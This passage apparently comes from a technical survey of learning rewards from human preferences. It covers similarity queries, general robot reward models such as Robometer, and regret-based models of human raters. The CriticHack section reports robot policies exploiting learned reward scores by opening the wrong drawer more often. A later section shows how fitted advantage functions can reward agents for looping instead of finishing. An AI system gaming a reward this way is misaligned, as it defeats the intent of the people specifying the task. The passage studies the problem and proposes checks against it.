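Knowledge from earlier tasks can mislead in a similar way. A robot arm can close a door by slamming into it, and *PEBBLE* made some progress on this task when it learned from human answers. Hejna and Sadigh's pre-trained reward encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first. They expect that training a reward model from scratch would work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

### Asking people what is alike

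In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) get the general knowledge from people instead. A person watches three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. Two paths that both pass over the laptop may look different, but someone who cares about the laptop should still group them together. This also assumes that people's answers depend on which features matter to them in general, not on what they want today.

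A network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers and learns to place similar trajectories close together. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the similar pair and $N$ is the odd one out, the loss is

$$\max\big(d(P_1,P_2) - d(P_1,N) + m,\ 0\big)$$

plus the same expression with $P_1$ and $P_2$ swapped. Here $d$ is the squared distance between two lists and $m$ is a safety margin. If the similar pair is 4 apart, the odd one is 3 from $P_1$ and the margin is 1, this part of the loss is 2. It falls to zero once the odd one is at least 1 further away than the partner. Ordinary comparisons then train a small reward network on top of these lists.

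In simulation, a program answered the questions using four hidden features, such as the distance to a laptop. With 1,000 similarity answers, the method predicted new preferences better than all the alternatives on a small grid and for a robot arm with 2,037 inputs. With 100 answers for the arm, it predicted them no better than an untrained network.

The alternatives give the most direct evidence that general knowledge can do harm. One, a network trained without any answers to compress and reconstruct trajectories, did about as well as other methods on the grid but very badly on the arm. Networks trained on comparisons from several simulated people with different preferences also often did worse than an untrained network. Bobu and colleagues suggest that these networks had learned features that merely correlated with the preferences in the training data.

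Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 ordinary comparisons about an arm carrying a mug near a laptop. A network trained on the pooled similarity answers recovered the two relevant features with half the error of an untrained network. It also improved predictions of each person's preferences, although by much less than in simulation. The improvement was almost the same when the researchers left out that person's own similarity answers, so one group's answers can help predict someone else's preferences.

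Some participants found it hard to choose when two trajectories matched on height above the table and another two matched on distance from the laptop. They may then have chosen based on which feature they cared about more, although the method assumes that people don't do this. The researchers also told participants beforehand which two features to consider, so the study did not test whether similarity questions can uncover a feature that nobody has named.

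## The case for one reward model for many tasks

*PrefO2O* needed no answers about a new task, but it had no input for what a person wanted. A general reward model gets that from a one-sentence instruction, such as "put the bowl on the table". It is trained once, on recordings of many robots doing many tasks, and then scores a video of a new task by how well the robot is carrying out the instruction. The argument is that nobody should have to compare clips of the new task, and that changing the agent's task requires changing only the instruction.

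Most of the general knowledge comes from vision-language models, which learn from images and text on the internet. Researchers first used these models as raters for one task at a time, and later trained them to score robots on any task.

### A program as the rater

The simplest way to turn a sentence into a reward uses two networks that convert images and text into lists of numbers, so that an image and its caption get similar lists. If $F_I(o_t)$ is the list for the camera image at step $t$ and $F_L(l)$ is the list for the task description, the reward is

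$$r_t = \frac{F_L(l)\cdot F_I(o_t)}{\lVert F_L(l)\rVert\,\lVert F_I(o_t)\rVert}$$

This is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. According to *Preference VLM* (2025), the reward follows an expert's progress only loosely and is often too coarse for handling objects, so the model also needs human feedback.

In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), a vision-language model compares two images instead. The program first prompts the model to describe both images and discuss how well each achieves the goal, then gives it this discussion and prompts it to choose the first image, the second, or no clear difference. These choices replace the rater's answers, and the rest of the 2017 loop stays much the same. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the method to existing recordings, dropping the undecided pairs and fitting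 the others with the Bradley-Terry formula.

This saves the rater's time, but the program still has to train a new reward model for every task. Two still images also don't show how the robot got there. A robot that swings a full mug past someone's face can end in the same position as one that carries it carefully.

### Labels from the clock

In a recording of a successful run, a program can use the time of each frame to label progress, so no person has to. If the robot finishes at frame $T$, the program can assume that it was $t/T$ of the way there at frame $t$, so the target after 15 of 60 frames is 0.25. A model that learns to predict these targets from the video and the instruction can then reward progress on other tasks.

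Such a model may learn only that later frames score higher. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore also trains its model on rewound videos, in which the robot appears to undo its work and the score should drop. The method starts from a small set of demonstrations and learns variations of those tasks from an instruction and a little practice. It did twice as well as the alternatives in simulation and improved a real two-armed robot's existing policies fivefold.

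In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) gave each complete run a single grade from 1 to 5. They chose grades after a test on three simulated tasks, in which agents learned faster from learned progress scores than from a learned yes-or-no verdict. Public recordings mostly show successes, so the team made failed examples from them. For example, a video of a robot putting a cup on a shelf becomes a failure when paired with the instruction "put the bowl on the shelf", and a partial success when cut off halfway.

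They trained two models on 45,000 graded runs, and one came first among 22 models on their own benchmark, ahead of much larger general models. On a real robot, training on the larger model's grades worked better than training on grades from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, but not as well as training on rewards from a person.

### Robometer

Real failures are common but hard to label. If a robot grasps a cup, drops it and picks it up again, it isn't obvious how much progress to assign to each frame. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by returning to comparisons, since people can tell that a failed attempt was worse than a success without knowing how far it got.

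The Robometer model was trained on 1.06 million trajectories from 21 types of robot and from people working in kitchens. About 140,000 of these come from collections that mix successes and failures, and nearly three-quarters of those are simulated. Training took two days on four graphics processors.

The researchers built the model by adding three outputs to a vision-language model with four billion weights. It takes an instruction and one or two videos, each reduced to eight frames. After each frame of the first video, one output estimates progress from 0 to 1, and another estimates the chance that the task is complete. Both use only the frames up to that point, because later frames don't exist yet when a robot is training. After the second video, the third output estimates the chance that the first video shows the better attempt. Both videos have the same number of frames, so the model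 can't use length to judge quality.

Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}$$

All three are cross-entropy losses. For progress, the model assigns probabilities to ten levels, and the target is $t/T$ for successful runs. For success, the target is 0 until the task is finished and 1 from then on. For preference, the model computes a number $z$ from the two videos together, and the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula converts $z$ into the probability that the first video is better. Here $z$ is not the difference between two summed rewards, and it need not agree with the progress estimates. The agent trains on the progress estimates, so the comparisons only help to train the network that produces the reward, whereas in the 2017 method they defined the reward.

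The program builds its pairs in three ways. In the first, two videos have the same instruction but different outcomes, and the program labels the more successful one as preferred. In the second, the videos show different tasks, and the program picks the instruction for one of them. It labels that video as preferred and gives the other a progress target of zero throughout. In half of these pairs, both videos come from the same dataset, so that the background doesn't reveal which one matches the instruction.

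The third way needs only one successful video. The program might play frames 1 to 6 for the winner. For the loser, it would play the same frames and then play backwards to frame 3, so the loser's progress targets rise and then fall.

People did some of the judging for this, although no rater compares clips. More than 12,000 of the runs come from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies and score the results. The researchers also watched ten videos from each dataset to mark when the task was finished, because operators often keep recording afterwards.

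### How well Robometer ranks runs

The main test used recordings of failed, mediocre and successful runs from three universities, in scenes that were not in the training data. A model's score is the share of pairs of runs it puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, so random guessing gives about 0. Robometer scored 0.64, and the two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. A version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data scored 0.55, so the larger dataset seems to account for more of the improvement than the method does.

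Removing parts of the method showed what the comparisons add:

| Version | Ranking score | Average gap between final scores of successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed runs | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress, comparisons and failed runs | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Smaller network in place of the vision-language model | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Most of the gain came before the model had trained on any failed run. The rewound pairs contributed more than either of the other two kinds, and leaving them out lowered the score to 0.48. The researchers also tried the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate score for each video and got only 0.33.

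The result in the last row is the best evidence that a general reward model depends on what a vision-language model has already learned. The test is imperfect because the replacement had only 500 million weights, and it still had some general knowledge from the smaller pretrained networks that supplied its image and text inputs.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also compared Robometer with the method from *RL-VLM-F*. Given two runs of different quality, Robometer picked the better one 82.5% of the time. The *RL-VLM-F* method, using GPT-5 mini and only the last frame of each run, did so 55.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

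On a real robot arm, the starting policy moved a bowl from a dish rack to the table in 20% of attempts. After about 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, it succeeded in 85%. With RoboReward it reached 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object. In a two-step task, putting corn in a pot and then adding the lid, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, but the differences are large. Robometer also detected when each run was complete, so people only had to put the objects back.

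### What the built pairs assume

In every pair, the video that comes closer to completing the instruction wins. The method never pairs two runs that count as equally successful, so the comparisons don't show which of them a person would prefer. In effect, the method assumes that people care only about success at the instruction.

Under the clock labels, every moment of a successful run counts as an equal step forward. If a robot backs away from a cup to get a better grip and then succeeds, the retreat counts as progress, even though the same movement counts as a loss in a rewound video. Reducing each video to eight frames also hides most differences in speed and smoothness.

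People's comparisons can express much more than whether a task succeeded, such as a preference for defensive driving or human-like hand movements. But a general reward model scores a trajectory the same way for everyone who types the same sentence.

A longer instruction can express some of this. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues gave Robometer the instruction to make coffee, its progress estimate stalled and sometimes fell, but with a more detailed instruction it rose steadily. Whoever writes the instruction therefore has to specify some of the task, as in the 2017 experiments, but now a program rather than a person has to understand a phrase like "without spilling".

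Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested how well reward models can do this on real robot runs from RoboArena, where evaluators had scored several attempts at each task from 0 to 100. They checked how often a model's total reward ranked two attempts in the same order as the evaluator had. The models were ReWiND, GVL and Robo-Dopamine. GVL asks a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to estimate progress, and Robo-Dopamine is a vision-language model trained to do so.

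For picking up and placing objects, the three models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for turning objects and for pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard.

In one of the researchers' own recordings, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot knocked the lid into the bowl, and all three models still gave high rewards. The preference for avoiding the bowl was already in the instruction, so wording it more carefully would not have helped.

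Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of recordings of bad behaviour. When they added written descriptions of typical failures to GVL's prompt, its agreement with people barely changed. Adding videos of real failures improved agreement by about 8% on the simple tasks. Agreement on pouring and tool use improved by about 10%, but only when the examples also included a low score for each bad moment.

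One objection is that the models lack information about forces and touch, which cameras don't record. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge the same behaviour well without that information.

They recommend training on many real failures but did not test Robometer, which was trained that way. However, most of the failures in its training data are failures to complete the task, and its developers acknowledge that they did not train it to recognise dangerous situations. The developers also expect it to miss rare failures, and to miss failures that depend on forces until the result is visible.

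A general model may still be a good starting point for learning the rest. Robometer's ranking score on a collection of 11,000 robot failures and corrections rose from 0.44 to 0.80 after further training on that collection. The original vision-language model scored only 0.10 after the same training. The labels again recorded success and failure, so the experiment does not show whether a few comparisons could teach the model one person's taste.

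### Newer models and a harder test

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and tests 27 reward models and general models on 1,117 videos of real robots. Its labels record what the robot had achieved at each moment, including setbacks such as dropping an object or knocking over a shelf it had just filled. The table gives the same ranking score as before and two measures of how well each model detects setbacks.

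| Model | Ranking score | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.65 | 24% | 70% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |

The top two general models are better at ranking complete runs than any model built for robots. Someone who only needs to pick the best of several runs may therefore no longer need a specialized reward model.

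None of the models detects setbacks reliably. Flora-Rewarder catches almost half of them, but most of its alarms are false. VLAC-Cut was trained on runs with failures and recoveries but still misses nearly three-quarters of the setbacks. Robometer does better on one important kind of setback, detecting more than half of the cases in which the robot achieves something and then undoes it.

Putting an object in the wrong place is especially hard to detect, because it looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction. The robot-specific models detected at most half of these mistakes. When the decisive part of the scene was not visible to the camera, no model had an output for "cannot judge".

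These results also weaken some earlier evidence. Many papers measure how closely a model's score follows elapsed time in successful videos, and Robometer reached 0.94 out of 1 on this measure. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that a model could get 1 just by reporting the elapsed time.

*Dream2Reward* (2026) uses only successful demonstrations. Its model learns to predict how the scene should change if the task is going well, and the reward depends on how closely the actual change matches the prediction. This method needs no constructed failures or comparisons, but the model still learns what counts as good only from successful runs.

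### Training an agent on the score

Some researchers already use Robometer as a standard for other reward models. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) uses it as an "oracle reward upper bound". In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on Robometer's scores and examined what the robots had learned.

The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. At first it succeeded in 17% of runs and opened the upper drawer instead in 14%. Training on Robometer's scores raised success by 10 percentage points but also wrong-drawer failures by 11. Training on the simulator's record of success raised success by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures by less than 2. RoboReward's larger model had much the same effect as Robometer.

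The results were similar on a physical arm. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials, compared with 24% for the policies trained on Robometer and 10% for those trained on the simulator's record.

The usual checks would have missed this. The success rate rose, and on the starting policy's runs Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But in most of those failures the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to score low. When the failure was a wrong-drawer run, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

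Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that has a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, like the one that Ziegler and colleagues used for language models. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the probability of each run $\tau$ by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. When the penalty is strong, any kind of run whose average reward is above the overall average becomes more common. On the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer runs 0.61. The average for all runs was 0.32, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18.

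Suppose, for simplicity, that every run gets the average reward of its kind and $\beta$ is 0.5. Under the formula, successes then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer runs from 14% to 23%, while other failures become less common. The measured rates after training were 27% for successes and 25% for wrong-drawer runs. Wrong-drawer runs could become more common even if Robometer scored them below successes, because it only had to score them well above runs that did almost nothing.

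When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one. Its training included pairs with the wrong instruction, which should have taught it to check whether a video matches the instruction. But videos of two different tasks usually differ in much more than one object, so a model can tell them apart without identifying which drawer the instruction names. Luo and colleagues recommend training on harder pairs, in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

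This complicates Lee and colleagues' finding that, in their simulated tasks, agents performed better when trained on reward models that graded recorded runs more accurately, with a correlation of 0.83. Average accuracy may be a good guide when most failures are obvious, but it can hide a rare kind of failure that training then makes common.

Luo and colleagues propose running the starting policy before training, labeling the outcomes, and comparing the average reward of wrong-object runs with that of the runs they could replace. This check gave the right prediction in all nine of their studies, and the team made seven of these predictions before training. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block but could pick up a similar cube instead. The check predicted trouble in one of three cube arrangements, where the share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. The share fell to zero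 in the other two.

They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each run, the program returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the images again and has Robometer score the new ones. Opening the wrong drawer then earns nothing, because the new images show it closed. With this reward, wrong-drawer failures rose by only 2 points and success rose by 14.

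On a physical robot, nobody can reset the scene this way, and a person has to watch the runs and label them for the check. The checks used between 120 and 512 runs, so even a reward model that needs no comparisons may require someone to judge a few hundred attempts at the new task.

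## Do people judge what happens in a clip or how good the decisions were?

Most methods that fit a reward to comparisons assume that raters add up the rewards inside each clip. Knox and colleagues describe a case in which people probably don't. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash steers away and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape is penalized and the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would still prefer the second.

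A learner that assumes people compare partial returns has to attribute that answer to the rewards inside the two clips, so it may learn a reward function that favors scraping walls.

### Counting where a clip begins and ends

To take the coming crash into account, a preference model needs a measure of how good a state is. The value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the average return that the best possible policy would collect from that state onward. In the van's world, a cell next to the destination has a value of 50, and a cell one white road cell further away has a value of 49.

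Regret is the value that the agent gave away during the clip. When an action always has the same result in the same state, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R_\sigma + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where $R_\sigma$ is the partial return. The best possible decisions give a regret of zero, and anything worse gives a positive number. Knox and colleagues put regret into the usual logistic formula, with the signs arranged so that less regret is better:

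$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(B)-\text{regret}(A))}}$$

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal and gets a reward of −1 for each step. Two clips of two steps each begin five steps from the goal, where the value is −5. In clip A the agent walks towards the goal and ends at a value of −3. In clip B it walks away and ends at −7. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model gives each a 50% chance of being picked. The regret of A is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The regret of B is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, because each of its two steps loses one point and requires another step to undo it. The regret model therefore predicts that the rater will pick A 98% of the time.

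In a deterministic task, the two models predict the same preferences between clips that start in the same state and run to the end, because the start values cancel and there is no later reward to count. Their predictions can differ for short clips cut from the middle of a run, which are what raters usually see.

Chance adds a complication, because a good decision can turn out badly. A lottery ticket that costs 1 and pays 100 one time in a thousand loses 0.90 on average. Should a rater who sees somebody buy the winning ticket approve? For such cases Knox and colleagues define regret by the decisions alone:

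$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Buying the ticket has a regret of 0.90 whether or not it wins.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also consider a model that counts the luck. Change in expected return is

$$\Delta(\sigma) = \big(R_\sigma + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

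The winning ticket scores +99 and a losing one −1. In a task without chance, this score is regret with the sign reversed, so only a task that involves chance can show which of the two better describes people's judgments.

Both models use the value of the best possible play, which a rater may not know. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the bootstrapped return model that Marklund and Van Roy proposed in 2024 is closely related to change in expected return but does not assume that the values come from an optimal policy, or that the rater knows how the environment responds to actions.

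Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, assume instead that raters extrapolate the behaviour they are watching. The score of a clip with $L$ steps is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^{L-1}\big(Q^{\pi}(s_L,a_L)+\xi\big)$$

The sum covers the rewards before the last step, with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1. $Q^{\pi}$ is the average return from the last step onwards if the agent keeps following its current policy $\pi$, and $\xi$ is the rater's error in guessing $Q^{\pi}$. Suppose the agent in clips A and B usually takes twice as many steps as it needs. If we ignore the discount and the error, A scores −2 − 6 = −8 and B scores −2 − 14 = −16. A rater can see that B is heading the wrong way without knowing the shortest path.

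This formula doesn't account for where the clip started, so an agent that starts close to the goal and moves inefficiently can score higher than one that starts far away and moves efficiently.

### What people chose in the van's world

Knox and colleagues compared the partial-return and regret models in the delivery-van task, after teaching participants every price. The van's moves involve no chance, so the experiment could not separate regret from change in expected return. Each clip showed up to three moves. From nearly 30 million possible pairs, the researchers first chose pairs that covered a range of differences in partial return and in value, including many for which the two models predict opposite answers. They later added other kinds of pairs to help the partial-return model. The final data set had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

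To test the models, the researchers gave each one the true rewards, fitted only a scale factor, and measured its cross-entropy loss on held-out answers.

| Preference model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Start value, partial return and end value, with fitted weights | 0.55 |

The regret model matches people's answers more closely, but neither model predicts individual answers well. The other model's loss of 0.62 corresponds roughly to giving the actual answer a probability of 54%, compared with about 56% for regret.

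Knox and colleagues also looked at pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. Partial return predicts the same preference probability for all such pairs, but people's answers still varied with how much the van's position improved in each clip. The correlation was only about 0.3 but statistically significant.

The model with fitted weights shows how people's judgments differed from regret. If partial return has a weight of 1, regret requires a weight of 1 for the end value and −1 for the start value. The fitted weights were 0.94 and −0.53. People seem to have cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about what happened on the way, but they adjusted for where it started only about half as much as regret requires.

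The choice of model can change which clip we expect people to prefer. Suppose clip C starts three steps from the goal, and the agent steps away and then back. Clip D starts nine steps from the goal, and the agent takes two steps straight towards it. C has a regret of 2 and D has none, so the regret model gives D an 88% chance of being preferred. A model that ignores the start gives C a 98% chance, because C ends four steps closer to the goal. With the fitted weights, C's chance is 55%.

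The researchers chose many of the pairs because the models predicted different answers for them, so the loss figures are better evidence of which model is right when their predictions differ than of how often they differ on ordinary clips. The participants who remained after the comprehension test also understood the task unusually well, which should favour a model that assumes raters can recognise good decisions.

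### Learning the prices back

A better description of raters is useful only if it leads to better rewards. Knox and colleagues fitted the van's six prices to the human answers using each model of the raters, found the best policy for those prices, and scored that policy using the true prices. On their scale, a perfect policy scores 1 and random driving scores 0.

With only the 1,437 comparisons from the first round, the regret model scored 0.999 and the partial-return model scored −12.7. The partial-return model failed because both clips in a first-round pair always had the same number of moves before any ending, so summing rewards could not show whether an extra move was good or bad. Adding comparisons in which one clip ended sooner than the other largely fixed this problem.

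Both models led to near-optimal driving when learned from the full data set, and also when learned separately from each of ten parts of about 181 answers. With smaller parts of 18 to 91 answers, the regret model reached near-optimal driving more often than the other model, though the advantage was not statistically significant for the smallest parts.

A reward function learned on one map should also work on others. On 100 other maps with the same reward function, the two models did about equally well with the smallest and largest amounts of data. With two intermediate amounts, about 91 and 362 answers, the partial-return model failed to reach near-optimal driving roughly twice as often as the other model.

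Some of regret's advantage comes from the information in the answers. An answer based on regret depends on the whole route to the goal, including parts that no clip shows. Knox and colleagues generated 100 random versions of the task, each with its own rewards, and trained each model on answers from simulated raters who followed that model exactly. After 10 comparisons, the regret model found a near-optimal policy in 66 versions and the partial-return model in 52. After 3,000 comparisons, the figures were 96 and 91.

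### Changing how raters answer

If people don't answer as the learner assumes, the designer can change the assumption or try to change the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of changing the answers. As in the earlier study, participants learned all the rewards beforehand, and the researchers tested whether participants would use this knowledge differently.

In the first experiment, the screen showed a number for each clip, either its partial return, labelled as a score, or its regret, labelled as an opportunity cost. Nobody told participants to use the number. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised on 18 pairs, mostly with feedback, and then made 50 comparisons. The regret group learned to look for the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. The third experiment changed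 only the wording of the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", and each of the other groups answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

For each model, the table shows the share of answers in which people chose the clip that the model ranks higher, first for the control group and then for the group that the researchers tried to steer towards that model.

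| Experiment | People per group | Partial return: control, steered | Regret: control, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39–43 | 49%, 75% | 56%, 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54%, 76% | 69%, 75% |
| Training on one task, testing on another | 10 | 60%, 86% | 73%, 73% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 55%, 65% | 70%, 69% |

Showing people the number worked well for both models, so people can follow either model when they don't have to calculate the number themselves. This method can't be used in practice, because a program that could display the right number would already have the reward function.

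Training does not require such access to the reward during the comparisons, and it also worked for both models on the task where people had trained. The trained groups also answered a question that mentioned the quantity directly, for example by asking which path had the highest score so far, so some of the change may be due to the wording. When people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, they gave the regret rule 6.3 out of 7 and the partial-return rule 4.2.

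In practice, raters would have to train on a task with a known reward and then judge a different task. To test this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on the van task and then taught them a new game, in which a spaceship flies through asteroid fields to reach Earth. People who had trained on partial return also used it to judge the spaceship game. Training on regret made no difference to how well people's answers about the new game matched regret.

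The researchers suspect fatigue. The regret group found it harder to focus and felt less able to work out the quantity, although they agreed with their rule more than the other group did. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group already matched regret 73% of the time. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, since untrained people seem to do something like that anyway, but have not tried it.

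Rewording the question had a modest effect on partial return and no detectable effect on regret. The 2017 rule that raters should judge only events they saw in the clip was a firmer version of the partial-return question, so it may have brought answers closer to the formula Christiano and colleagues were fitting.

In all four experiments, the preferences of the control group, whom nobody had steered, matched regret better than partial return, by 7 to 15 percentage points. This supports the earlier finding with new participants, although the same research group ran the studies and all of the tasks were small grids. The samples were also small and selective. In the rewording experiment, the researchers removed the data of 33 of 60 people for poor understanding or inattention.

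When people's choices agreed more closely with a preference model, the rewards learned with that model were usually better, but not always. People trained on partial return in the van task matched that model well, yet the rewards learned from their choices were often poor. The clips lacked information the learner needed, because most showed random moves and few pairs showed one run ending before the other. When the researchers added 50 simulated comparisons in which one van reached the destination early, the learned rewards improved considerably.

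The spaceship results show the opposite mismatch. Rewards learned from the group trained on regret led to near-optimal play more often than rewards learned from the control group, even though the regret group's answers were no closer to the regret model. Each group had only ten people, so this result is hard to interpret.

### Luck and decisions

Only one of these experiments bears directly on whether people judge outcomes or decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the van's world. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one, chosen at random, with no extra penalty. Entering is a good gamble when the van is far from its destination and a bad one when it is close. A rater may therefore see the van enter a tunnel sensibly and come out somewhere worse, or enter one foolishly and come out somewhere better.

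Ten people answered the plain question of which path they preferred. Change in expected return, which counts the luck, matched 68% of their answers, and regret, which ignores it, matched 66%. With so few people, this difference doesn't show that either model is better.

Two more groups of ten people answered questions meant to separate the two models. Asking which path reflected better decision-making lowered the match with regret to 61%, though the drop could be due to chance. To steer people towards change in expected return, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", but the match with that model rose only to 69%. By the loss measure, this question unintentionally moved people's answers significantly closer to regret.

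The evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they judge decisions apart from luck. They seem to consider where the agent ends up. It is still unclear whether they penalize an agent for bad luck, and this may depend on the task and on what the rater thinks the question is for.

### When a learner takes advantage for reward

Most existing programs assume that people judge clips by partial return. If people answer by something like regret, it is surprising that these programs work at all. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what a program learns when it assumes partial return but people answer by regret.

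The program uses the logistic formula to fit a function that gives every step a number, and the designer calls this function a reward. But if the answers come from regret, the function that fits them is the optimal advantage,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The advantage is the regret for a single step, with the sign reversed. In the task where the true reward is −1 for a step in any direction, the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away from it.

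An agent that trains on the exact advantage as if it were a reward still learns the right behaviour. In every state, the best actions have an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative one, so an agent can get the highest possible return, 0, only by always taking a best action. Learning may even be easier, because the advantage gives the agent feedback on its direction at every step, while the true reward gives none until the agent reaches the goal. In tests on 100 small grids, agents learned faster from an advantage function fitted to simulated comparisons than from the true reward.

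Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why the partial-return assumption works so well in practice even though it describes people poorly. The explanation would also fit what happened in *Enduro*, where human raters tended to reward progress towards overtaking a car before the official score changed.

However, a fitted advantage function has errors, and one kind can make the agent avoid the goal. For clips of equal length, the program can add the same number to every step without changing its predictions. If it adds 0.5 in the example, a step towards the goal earns 0.5 and a step away earns −1.5. Walking back and forth loses 1 on every round trip, so the agent still has reason to finish. If it adds 1.5, the two steps earn 1.5 and −0.5, so every round trip gains 1 and the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

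Rewards that are too low have the opposite effect. An agent that should keep going learns to end the run, like the robot that learns to fall over when it loses a point at every step.

Knox and colleagues compared two kinds of agent in 1,080 tests on small grids. One treated the fitted function as a reward, and the other took the action with the highest advantage. Their performance differed in only 75 tests. In 73 of these, the researchers could tell which agent would do better from whether the best loop gained or lost points and whether the task called for finishing.

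As a partial remedy, they included clips that continue past the end of a run, with the reward fixed at zero for every step after the end. This moved the highest advantage in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. They still warn against relying on the partial-return assumption, because a bias for or against ending a run often remained.

Learning the advantage instead of the reward also has a drawback that does not depend on errors. The advantage describes the best decisions in one environment, while the reward describes what a person wants. If a road on the van's map closes, the rewards for driving on brick and white road are still correct, but the advantage of each turn may not be. A designer who wants to reuse what was learned on a new map therefore needs the reward itself.

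### The same question for language models

Chatbot training treats each response as a clip of one step. It trains the language model to get the highest score for its next response and uses a discount factor of zero, so it doesn't count how the rest of the conversation might go.

Knox and colleagues argue that this choice has no justification under the partial-return assumption, because a conversation has many turns and the rewards of later ones should count. But if the learned score is an advantage, it already includes the effect of a response on the rest of the conversation, as the rater judges it, so choosing the response with the highest score is correct. Designers could run the same code under either assumption, changing only how they describe it.

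This argument makes the practice coherent, but it doesn't show that raters of written answers think ahead. The comparisons that support regret came from people who were judging a van on a grid and knew all the prices and the whole map.

### Training a policy with no reward model

If the fitted function is an advantage, the designer doesn't need to train an agent on it with reinforcement learning, because the program can take the action with the highest advantage in each state. Adding a constant to every step does no harm here, because the same action still has the highest advantage. But finding that action is hard when there are very many to choose from, as with all the possible replies to a prompt.

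In 2023, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues used the regret model to derive contrastive preference learning, which learns a policy directly from comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that this avoids the hardest part of learning a reward under the regret model, which is recomputing the best possible behaviour every time the reward changes.

SP3O also uses no reward model, but it assumes that raters extrapolate. The program runs the current policy, cuts the runs into clips and asks several raters to compare each pair. It estimates the gap between the two clips' scores from the share of raters who choose the first clip. If 88% choose it, the logistic formula implies a gap of about 2. The program then makes the actions in the first clip more likely if that clip won and less likely if it lost, with a larger change for a larger gap. A limit on each change keeps the new policy close to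 the one that produced the clips.

The method gives a reason for choosing one clip length over another. For a fixed amount of viewing, Assmus and colleagues prove that with probability $1-\delta$ the error in estimating how good a policy is from its clips is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{L\,\ln(2/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2\,N}} \;+\; \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

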